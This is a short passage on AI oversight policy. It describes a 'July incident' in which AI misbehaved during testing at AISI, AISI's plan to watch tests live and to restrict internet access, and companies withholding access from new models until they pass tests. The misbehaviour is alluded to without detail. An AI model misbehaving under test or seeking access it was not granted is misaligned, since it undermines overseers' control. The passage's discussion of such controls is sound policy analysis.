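A short plateau could still be useful. Drexler expected gradual progress to give people experience with AI that misbehaves in troublesome but not catastrophic ways, and the July incident gave AISI such experience. It now plans to watch tests as they run and to require a reason for allowing internet access. Companies could similarly give each more capable version little access until it has passed its own tests. They would lose some of the speed that made them automate, and a company whose competitors upgraded overnight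 might decide not to wait.
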